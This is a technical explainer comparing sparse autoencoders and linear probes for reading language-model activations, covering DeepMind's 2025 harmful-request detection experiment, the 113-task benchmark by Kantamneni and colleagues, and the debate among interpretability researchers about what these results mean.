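# Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the turn to pragmatic interpretability

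## Two ways to read a model's internal activations

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing by studying its activations, the numbers it produces internally, as well as its outputs. In a large language model, activations are easy to record but very hard to interpret. Much recent work relies on one of two tools for interpreting them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one concept chosen in advance, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a sentence is in French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands or even millions of candidate concepts from the activations, without labels or a concept chosen in advance. Researchers then inspect the dictionary to see what it contains.

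For a couple of years SAEs drew much of the field's effort, partly because they don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance and so might find something nobody had thought to look for. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods mostly did better. As a result, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that they were giving basic SAE research a lower priority. How much of the original hope for SAEs is still justified, especially the hope of discovering unexpected concepts, depends a good deal on what SAEs and linear probes compute and on which hope one has in mind.

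### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small models whose residual streams hold 512 and 1,024 numbers per token, while those of larger models hold several thousand.

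One can treat a list of 512 numbers as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. The working assumption behind both probes and SAEs is that concepts correspond to directions in that space, and that an activation points further along a direction the more strongly the concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". An activation that carries several concepts at once is then a weighted sum,

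$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength.

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that a model represents some concepts as directions in its activation space, and a strong form, that it represents all concepts this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts the success of probes and SAEs as support for the weak form, and cites work showing that the strong form is false for some models. A probe depends only on the weak form holding for the concept in question, while an SAE meant to list everything a model represents depends on something close to the strong form.

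The individual entries, called neurons, are hard to interpret one at a time because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. For several years most researchers thought polysemantic neurons were the norm, though some argued in 2026 that single neurons are mostly readable.

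The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks trained to compress artificial features into a layer with too few dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored extra features in directions that were not perpendicular. This caused some interference, but it was tolerable because two rare features seldom occur together. Language has many rare features. The paper gives the example of people with only modest public profiles, whom language models can recall even though their names presumably occur less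 than once in a million tokens.

A toy network is weak evidence about a large one, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. But if superposition is common, it explains why researchers thought they needed a new tool. An SAE can return more directions than the space has dimensions, unlike older methods for finding structure without labels, such as principal component analysis.

### The linear probe

The usual probe is logistic regression. For an activation $x$ it computes

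$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $x$, $b$ is a single offset, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5. On a 512-number activation the whole probe consists of 513 numbers. Because it uses every dimension, people also call it a dense probe.

The probe learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. A researcher gathers texts that contain the concept (label 1) and texts that do not (label 0), runs the model on each and records an activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses the activation at the last token of each prompt, because by then the model has processed everything relevant. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p$ over the positive examples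 and $-\log(1-p)$ over the negative ones, usually with a small penalty on large weights.

A still simpler variant skips the optimisation. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and use the difference as the direction:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

The "gender direction" from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" is a difference of means with one example on each side. A difference of means doesn't account for how the activations spread around their averages. Logistic regression can partly correct for this, but it is more likely to overfit a small training set.

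The standard score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two positive texts score 2.0 and 0.6, and two negative texts score 0.8 and -0.5. The positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but somewhat misleading for judging a deployed detector. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts still produces about a hundred false alarms for every harmful prompt.

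A linear probe's good score shows that information is linearly available at a layer, but not that the network uses it there as a single concept. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with a dog-head detector at some layer. The layer before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a linear probe on that earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately, even though the network has not yet combined the parts. This distinction matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the network works, but hardly matters to someone who wants a working alarm, provided the correlation holds up on new data.

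### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small separate network that takes an activation apart and puts it back together:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder on the left turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, and the ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Each entry of this list is a latent. The decoder on the right has one direction in activation space for each latent, and sums these directions, weighted by the latents' values, to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Many papers call latents "features". Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" can also mean a concept the model itself represents, and researchers disagree about whether the two match.

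Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, which charges for every unit of latent activity, so that the SAE does best when it explains each activation with a few latents. Without some such pressure, a dictionary larger than the space could rebuild an activation in endlessly many ways, with no reason for any of them to mean anything. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. There is a loophole here, since an SAE could shrink all its latents and lengthen its decoder directions to match, paying less penalty for the same output. Cunningham and colleagues closed it by fixing the length of the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, closed it by multiplying each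 latent in the penalty by the length of its direction.

Later designs produce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed this design in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* to control sparsity directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero.

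An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the number active on an average token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest of these SAEs never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

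Latents come without names, and nobody can read through millions of them, so researchers use automated interpretation, which means showing a language model the texts that activate a latent and having it write a description. They usually check the description by having a language model predict from it alone how strongly the latent will fire on other texts, then correlating the predictions with the real values. A fluent description can still score poorly, as Cunningham and colleagues' results for the first five latents of one dictionary show. A latent described as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one for actions performed by a subject or object scored -0.11, a slight negative correlation.

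Templeton and colleagues used a different check, in which Claude 3 Opus rated from 0 to 3 how well a description fitted the text where a latent fired. This can detect a latent that fires on the wrong text, but not one that fails to fire on half the right text, which would make it unfit for use as a safety alarm. Sharkey and colleagues warn more generally that people have found plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

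Latents can also serve as inputs to a classifier, which puts SAEs in direct competition with linear probes. A sparse SAE probe is a logistic regression that uses only $k$ chosen latents in place of the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues chose them with a version of the difference of means. They averaged each latent over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and kept the $k$ latents with the largest gap between the two averages. Such a probe needs labels, as a dense one does, but it is appealing because people can read descriptions of its inputs.

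### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a model with only two dimensions and three concepts, "cooking", "French" and "law". According to Elhage and colleagues, the best way to pack three equally important and equally rare features into two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, so put the directions at 120 degrees to each other:

$$d_{\text{cook}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{French}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{law}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

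Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and -0.5 with each of the other two. Suppose the SAE uses these three directions in both its encoder and decoder, with no offsets, and the probe is for cooking, with $w = d_{\text{cook}}$ and $b = 0$.

A text strongly about cooking has the activation $2d_{\text{cook}} = (2, 0)$. The encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets 2, -1 and -1. The ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves latents of (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns $2d_{\text{cook}}$ exactly. A French text about cooking has the activation $d_{\text{cook}} + d_{\text{French}} = (0.5, 0.87)$. Its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and -1, so the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The SAE identifies the right two concepts, but the decoder returns a vector that points in the right direction and is only half as long as the original.

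The table adds two further activations for comparison.

| Activation | SAE latents (cooking, French, law) | Length rebuilt | Probe total | Probe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking at strength 2 | (2, 0, 0) | all | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Cooking and French, strength 1 each | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | half | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Cooking at strength 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) | all | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| French at strength 1 | (0, 1, 0) | all | -0.5 | 0.38 |

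The probe correctly detects whether cooking is present every time. But it returns the same 0.5 for a French recipe as for an English text that touches lightly on food, and its output doesn't indicate whether a text involves French or law. To detect French, a researcher has to think of looking for it, collect French examples and train another probe. The SAE's latents separate the two texts without anyone having to specify these concepts in advance.

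Interference between the directions causes the half-length reconstruction, and better training would not remove it. The three directions add up to zero, so any set of weights that ignores French and law must also ignore cooking. This also lowers the probe's total on the French recipe. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference is smaller there, though it does not vanish. More elaborate algorithms can separate such mixtures better than a single pass through an encoder. Bricken and colleagues decided against them, partly because SAE training scales easily to billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger method would recover features the language model itself cannot access.

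The L1 penalty also tends to make an SAE's latents too small. For the first activation in the table, a latent of 2 rebuilds the arrow perfectly, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss is lowest at 1.9, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this bias.

The example makes the SAE's task unrealistically easy in one respect, because it supplies the correct dictionary. A real SAE has to learn its directions from the activations, and a low loss does not guarantee that it has learned the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data where those features were known.

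### Three hopes for SAEs

People wanted several things from SAEs, and discussions of whether SAEs "work" often run them together.

One hope was that latents would be crisp, each standing for a single concept that a person can name. The best-known example is a latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they trained the SAE only on text. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that everything inside a model will be like this. A program may, for example, use a counter to track how many times it has run a loop. The counter has a definite role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a language model could well have directions of that kind. A large share of latents can still be crisp even if the rest are not.

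A much more ambitious hope was to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues wanted a full list because a claim such as "this model will never deliberately deceive" covers everything the model might do, and researchers could check the claim against the list. Cunningham and colleagues call this enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues note that the list alone would not be enough. A model that represents the world will also represent deception, so the useful claim would be that its deception features play no part in certain computations. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), the ideal dictionary would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no entry breaks down into smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues said their own set of features was incomplete, and by March 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it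 clear that SAEs in their current form were far from capturing any canonical set of concepts, if one exists.

SAEs are also used for unsupervised discovery, in the hope that they will surface a relevant concept that the researcher had not specified. Elhage and colleagues also had this in mind when they wrote of catching "unknown unknowns". *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks where the concept is an input, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks where it is the output, such as finding which concepts predict that a headline will get clicks. A researcher cannot start the second kind of task with a probe, because a probe needs a concept specified in advance. The answer may be a concept as familiar as "surprise" that the researcher had not thought to test.

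These claims differ greatly in strength, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear on them differently. A single important concept missing from the dictionary refutes completeness. It doesn't affect crispness, since the existing latents may all be clear, and it weakens discovery only to a limited extent, since discovery requires only that an SAE sometimes find something worth knowing. So when a probe beats an SAE at detecting a concept chosen beforehand, the result is strong evidence against completeness but weak evidence against discovery. Discovery has a separate weakness, because an unexpected finding is only as good as the description attached to the latent. The finding also counts in favour of SAEs only if a simpler method, such as reading the model's outputs or asking another model to look for patterns in them, would have missed it.

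## Detecting harmful requests: DeepMind's 2025 test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do something useful that a simpler tool could not. SAEs are hard to judge directly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the ones an SAE finds. The team therefore chose a downstream task, which is one that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible today. They chose the task of detecting when a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful because it has clear scores, people outside interpretability care about it, and they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

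### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

The team predicted that SAEs would beat dense probes on prompts that differed from the training data. They did not expect SAEs to win on prompts that resembled it, because dense probes, unlike SAEs, learn from labels.

A probe can pick up noise, spurious correlations or the true signal. Noise separates the training examples by chance but fails on new ones, and it stops mattering with enough data. Spurious correlations are harder to get rid of. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset happen to be long, a probe that measures length will also do well on new prompts from that dataset, and the problem will show up only on prompts from elsewhere.

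A dense probe can put a little weight on many such cues. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and language typical of someone trying to trick a model. They expected a good SAE to have a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each concept. A sparse SAE probe, limited to a handful of latents, would then have to use those for the important concepts and leave out the minor cues.

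This argument is reasonable, but it works only against weak spurious cues. If a spurious cue predicted the label very well, the latent for that cue would be among the first included in a sparse probe.

### The design

The experiment used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of one of Google's open-weight models, because probing worked most reliably at that layer. The probe has to return one score for a prompt of many tokens, so the team tried both taking the maximum over all tokens and reading only the marker that closes the user's turn. The maximum generally worked slightly better. The team suspects that the model collects information about the request at the closing marker.

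The team took harmful training prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. They then made both classes harder to classify. To some harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Most of these were role-play framings, and one was a string of text optimised by computer. To create harmless prompts that looked harmful, they wrapped some harmful text in innocuous instructions, such as asking only how many words it contained. They labelled prompts by the user's intent, so a harmful prompt kept its label even when a jailbreak got the model to comply.

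The out-of-distribution set took its prompts from new sources: AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset. Its jailbreaks were also new, and the team had deliberately used weaker ones for training. The innocuous instructions were different too, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

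The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a set DeepMind had already released. DeepMind had trained them on general pretraining-style text, and the team worried that this was unfair to SAEs on a chat task. They therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and finetuned the existing ones. Both helped about equally, so the main results use the finetuned SAEs, which were quicker to produce. Reinitialising some latents before finetuning, or adding the probe's training prompts to the training data, made no clear difference.

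### The dense probe won where it was supposed to lose

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set, 1.0 on the validation set and about 0.999 out of distribution. The training score means very little because each Gemma 2 9B activation has 3,584 numbers, and a probe with that many weights could almost certainly separate 4,046 examples perfectly even with random labels. The validation and out-of-distribution scores are more informative, and they surprised the team, who had thought harmful intent was complicated to detect.

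Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training set. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data improved single latents considerably, and the best one came close to the dense probe in some cases.

The team then tried sparse SAE probes with 2 to 50 latents, chosen either by difference of means or by a regression that pushes most weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results. According to the post's summary, a probe could fit the training set with about 20 latents, but according to its results section, 5 or more were enough to close most of the gap to the dense probe, with a small gap generally remaining. These probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training distribution but distinctly worse out of distribution, while the dense probe hardly changed. The team had predicted the opposite. Finetuning on chat data closed only about half the gap.

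They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This is less useful as a practical method, but it helps to show whether the SAE preserves the information a probe uses.

| | Training | Same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of dense probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| AUROC lost on original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
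| AUROC lost on finetuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.04 in AUROC means many more errors. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 wrongly orders about one in every thousand pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, compared with 40 to 50 at an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.95. Almost all of the loss occurs on out-of-distribution data.

The ranking of the two methods has held up better than the near-perfect score. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) collected 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and tested probes on each dataset after training them on the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, a dense probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the held-out datasets, where a probe on SAE latents scored 0.838.

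The choice of threshold matters too. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on a prompt set independent of the training data, probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

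### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at which latents best separated Alpaca from HarmBench, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could score well by detecting punctuation. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and normalised the text to remove them.

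The team weren't sure they would have noticed this with dense probes unless they had also read through the data by hand, because a dense probe's weights don't come with descriptions. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without an SAE, using simple methods such as looking at the pretraining texts on which a linear probe scores highest.

The cleaning also helped the dense probe. Without it, the probe would presumably have learned to use the question marks too and done worse on the out-of-distribution set. The final comparison therefore slightly understates what SAEs contributed, since the winning probe was trained on data that an SAE had helped clean.

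Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how bad this kind of flaw can be. They also trained probes to distinguish Alpaca prompts from harmful ones, and got more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Then they replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as malicious, and accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When they rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy on two of the datasets recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned a style of phrasing. Part of the drop may come from a badly placed threshold, which would not affect AUROC, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that dense probes are naturally immune to spurious correlations.

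### Why did the sparse probes do worse?

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, and suspect that more than one is right.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. The labels reflect the judgement of whoever built the datasets, and the model may have no matching concept. In that case even a perfect SAE would lack a latent for it, while a dense probe could still find a useful direction by combining many concepts. But the dense probe transferred well to other datasets, which would be odd if the labels reflected only the dataset builders' personal judgement. A commenter on the post suggested that the SAE might have captured the model's own, slightly different concept of harm, and that a fairer test would be to predict whether the model was about to refuse.

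The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly. One known fault is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops firing whenever a more specific latent applies. A latent for words beginning with S might not fire on "short" because "short" has its own latent. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption by randomly replacing 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis during SAE training, which breaks up words that usually occur together. Averaged over eight out-of-distribution datasets, SAE probe AUC rose by about 1.5 points on one small model and 2.4 on another, but probes on raw activations were still better. At least some of the gap therefore seems to come from fixable faults in training.

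Alternatively, the concepts may be missing from the dictionary altogether, so a sparse probe has to approximate them with other latents. The benefit from chat finetuning fits this explanation, but it fits badly learned latents equally well.

Finally, latents can also represent spurious patterns. The question-mark latent is a clear example, and Fomin's results suggest that it was not a rare exception. Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if its weight in the probe collapsed or changed sign when one dataset was left out of training, and found that 28% to 44% of the most important latents were shortcuts. A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using latents, compared with 89% using raw activations. If an SAE makes the source of a prompt easier to identify, restricting a probe to a few latents does not protect against learning the source.

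An SAE with badly learned or missing latents might need better training, whereas a concept that no good dictionary would contain is a problem for the whole method. If spurious latents are to blame, a researcher could delete them by hand before training the probe. Smith and colleagues point out that they had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, and the sparse probes still performed worse.

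### Does less information mean a worse probe?

A simpler explanation is that a probe on SAE latents could never have beaten a probe on activations. An SAE computes its latents from the activation and reconstructs that activation imperfectly, so it can only lose information. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason for the poor results on concept detection. The commenter who proposed the refusal test went further, arguing that because latents are also "basically linear", a probe on them can learn only some of the functions that a probe on activations can.

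The claim about information is correct, because processing a signal can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality). But a linear probe can use only the information that a weighted sum reveals. The ReLU in the encoder makes each latent a nonlinear function of the activation, so a weighted sum of latents can compute things that no weighted sum of the original numbers can.

The earlier example with cooking, French and law shows this. Suppose the task is to tell texts about any one of these topics from blank texts, which are about none of them and have activation (0, 0). The three topic directions add up to zero, so a linear probe's average score for the three topics equals its score for a blank text, whatever its weights. It therefore can't score all three topics higher than a blank text, and its best possible AUROC is 2/3. The SAE's latents are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0)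 and (0, 0, 1) for the topics and (0, 0, 0) for a blank text. Adding them up gives 1 for every topic and 0 for a blank text, which is a perfect AUROC.

But these latents contain less information than the activations. The activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) both become (1, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the latents which one was the input.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the general point with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains plenty of information about the enemy's plans in the classical sense, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. For a reader with limited abilities, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for this kind of information.

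The same applies to the probe on reconstructions. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, its score is

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x) + \text{constant},$$

which is just a weighted sum of all the latents. Nothing in the theorem guaranteed that it would lose 0.04 or 0.05 of AUROC. The loss is an experimental finding, and Smith and colleagues reasonably take it to suggest that the SAE discards something relevant to harmful intent.

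Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether latents could beat activations in practice, using synthetic data with more concepts than dimensions. The label depended on one concept, and the test set contained combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. Given the true dictionary, an algorithm that works out the active concepts afresh for each input led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. With a dictionary learned by a classical method, accuracy was 92% for up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations. The main problem was that many directions in the SAE's dictionary were substantially wrong, and running the per-input algorithm on that dictionary didn't make up for this.

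The possible gain looks much smaller on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. The classical method averaged 95.8% over eight text classification tasks, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. Those tests were all in distribution, so they don't show what would happen with new combinations of concepts. But they suggest that the SAE's deficit comes from what current SAEs learn and isn't mathematically necessary.

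### What the test says about SAEs

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote on X that the result tested whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely, two of the early hopes for them. He did not count it as a test of whether they can find unknown unknowns.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed that the experiment tested even those two. In his view, an SAE could split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, and sparse probes on its latents might still generalise no better than dense ones. He argued that the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, a claim about classifiers for which he thought the case had been fairly weak from the start. He also does not count a linear probe as interpretability when people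 use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. On that view, a win for probes means that the task needed interpretability less than people thought.

Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is pragmatic, they should be useful on tasks people care about, and that failing where probes succeed is "still a knock against SAEs". He would have been content with a score close to the dense probe's. He took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the SAEs were poor.

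Marks is right that the test could not have shown a clear win for SAEs, because the dense probe scored 0.999 out of distribution and even a perfect SAE could at best have tied it. But that doesn't explain why the SAEs failed to tie. A crisp and complete dictionary with a latent for harmful intent should have come very close to the probe's score using that latent alone. The gap therefore counts against the SAEs the team used, unless a good dictionary would leave out a concept like harmful intent, which the experiment can't settle.

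In reply to Marks, Rajamanoharan took a more modest view of SAEs. He compared them to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at a model or a dataset but often group things unhelpfully. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, he wrote, a supervised method will probably do better. He was also unsure whether SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Marks agreed with most of this. He accepted that anyone who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation probably did need to revise their views substantially, though he had never relied on that hope himself. He also thought that much of the value of interpretability came from uses other than discovering unknown problems.

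Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use. *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* develops this idea, arguing that interpretability is unlikely to improve a classifier when good training data are available, but might when every available example contains a spurious cue. In one experiment, all the professors in a set of biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so an ordinary classifier learned gender. Marks and his colleagues removed the gender-related concepts by hand and recovered a classifier for profession, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, which Marks took as a sign that the task was easier than he had expected. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often in practice if people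 put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Smith and colleagues called the harmful-intent result disheartening, but not enough on its own to make them turn away from SAE research. They gave it more weight because other groups were finding similar results, including Kantamneni and colleagues in their study of 113 classification tasks.

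## Larger benchmarks: 113 classification tasks and 500 concepts

A single task can mislead in either direction. Harmful intent may be an unusually bad fit for a dictionary of concepts, or the SAEs at one layer may lack the right latents. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. Their study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's test, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

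Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long.

### Choosing the latents

The SAEs in the main experiments had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents, while most tasks had about a thousand training examples. The team expected a few latents to carry the concept, so they ranked the latents by the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples. They kept the top 16 for a probe people could interpret, or the top 128 for better performance. They then trained a logistic regression on those latents with an L1 penalty, which can set the weights of unhelpful latents to zero.

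This ranking takes little compute, but it is crude. A latent that averages 5 on positive prompts and 3 on negative ones has a gap of 2, so it outranks a latent that averages 0.9 and 0, even if the second separates the two classes perfectly and the first is mostly noise. This probably doesn't matter much when a probe uses 128 latents, but it could hurt the smaller probes.

The competition consisted of five methods trained on the whole activation:

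- logistic regression, the usual dense probe
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activations to the directions along which they vary most
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the training texts with the most similar activations
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network

Each method got ten settings of its hyperparameters, the choices such as penalty size that a researcher has to make before training.

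### The quiver of arrows

With this many tasks and SAEs, a researcher could easily find cases where some SAE probe wins. Suppose ten probes are equally good, and each test score has an independent random error of about 0.01. The probe with the highest score will look about 0.015 better than it is. A researcher who trains many SAE probes and reports the one with the highest test score will therefore find an advantage even if none exists.

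Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a comparison they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagine a practitioner who has several methods (the arrows) and must pick one before seeing the test data. The practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and only then measures its AUROC on the test set. The experiment runs this procedure once with the baseline methods $P$ and once with the SAE probes added, and reports

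$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(P \cup \text{SAE}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(P).$$

If validation favours a baseline both times, $\Delta$ is zero. If the best baseline scores 0.91 on validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89, the practitioner switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.01. An SAE probe therefore makes $\Delta$ positive only if it beats the best baseline on both validation and the test.

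The team acknowledges that the procedure can put SAEs at a disadvantage. Each added probe is another chance for a lucky validation score, so adding a method that is only as good as the others can lower the average. But when they skipped the procedure and compared the best SAE probe directly with the baselines, the SAE probes still did worse.

The choice of layer may also have favoured the baselines a little. The team used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, but a concept might have its own latent at a different layer. A dense probe can make up for a badly chosen layer by combining many weak cues, which a probe with 16 latents mostly can't do. However, the team used test scores from the standard condition to choose which SAEs to include, which if anything helped the SAEs.

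### What happened on the 113 tasks

In the standard condition, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. This didn't surprise the team, because an SAE's reconstruction loses information and a dense probe already works well with plenty of labels. They had higher hopes for difficult conditions, where using a few meaningful latents might keep a classifier from learning the wrong thing.

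| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver of arrows | no meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | quiver of arrows | no meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no gain |
| Shifted test data | eight altered test sets | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

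The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and so gave no sensible basis for choosing a method.

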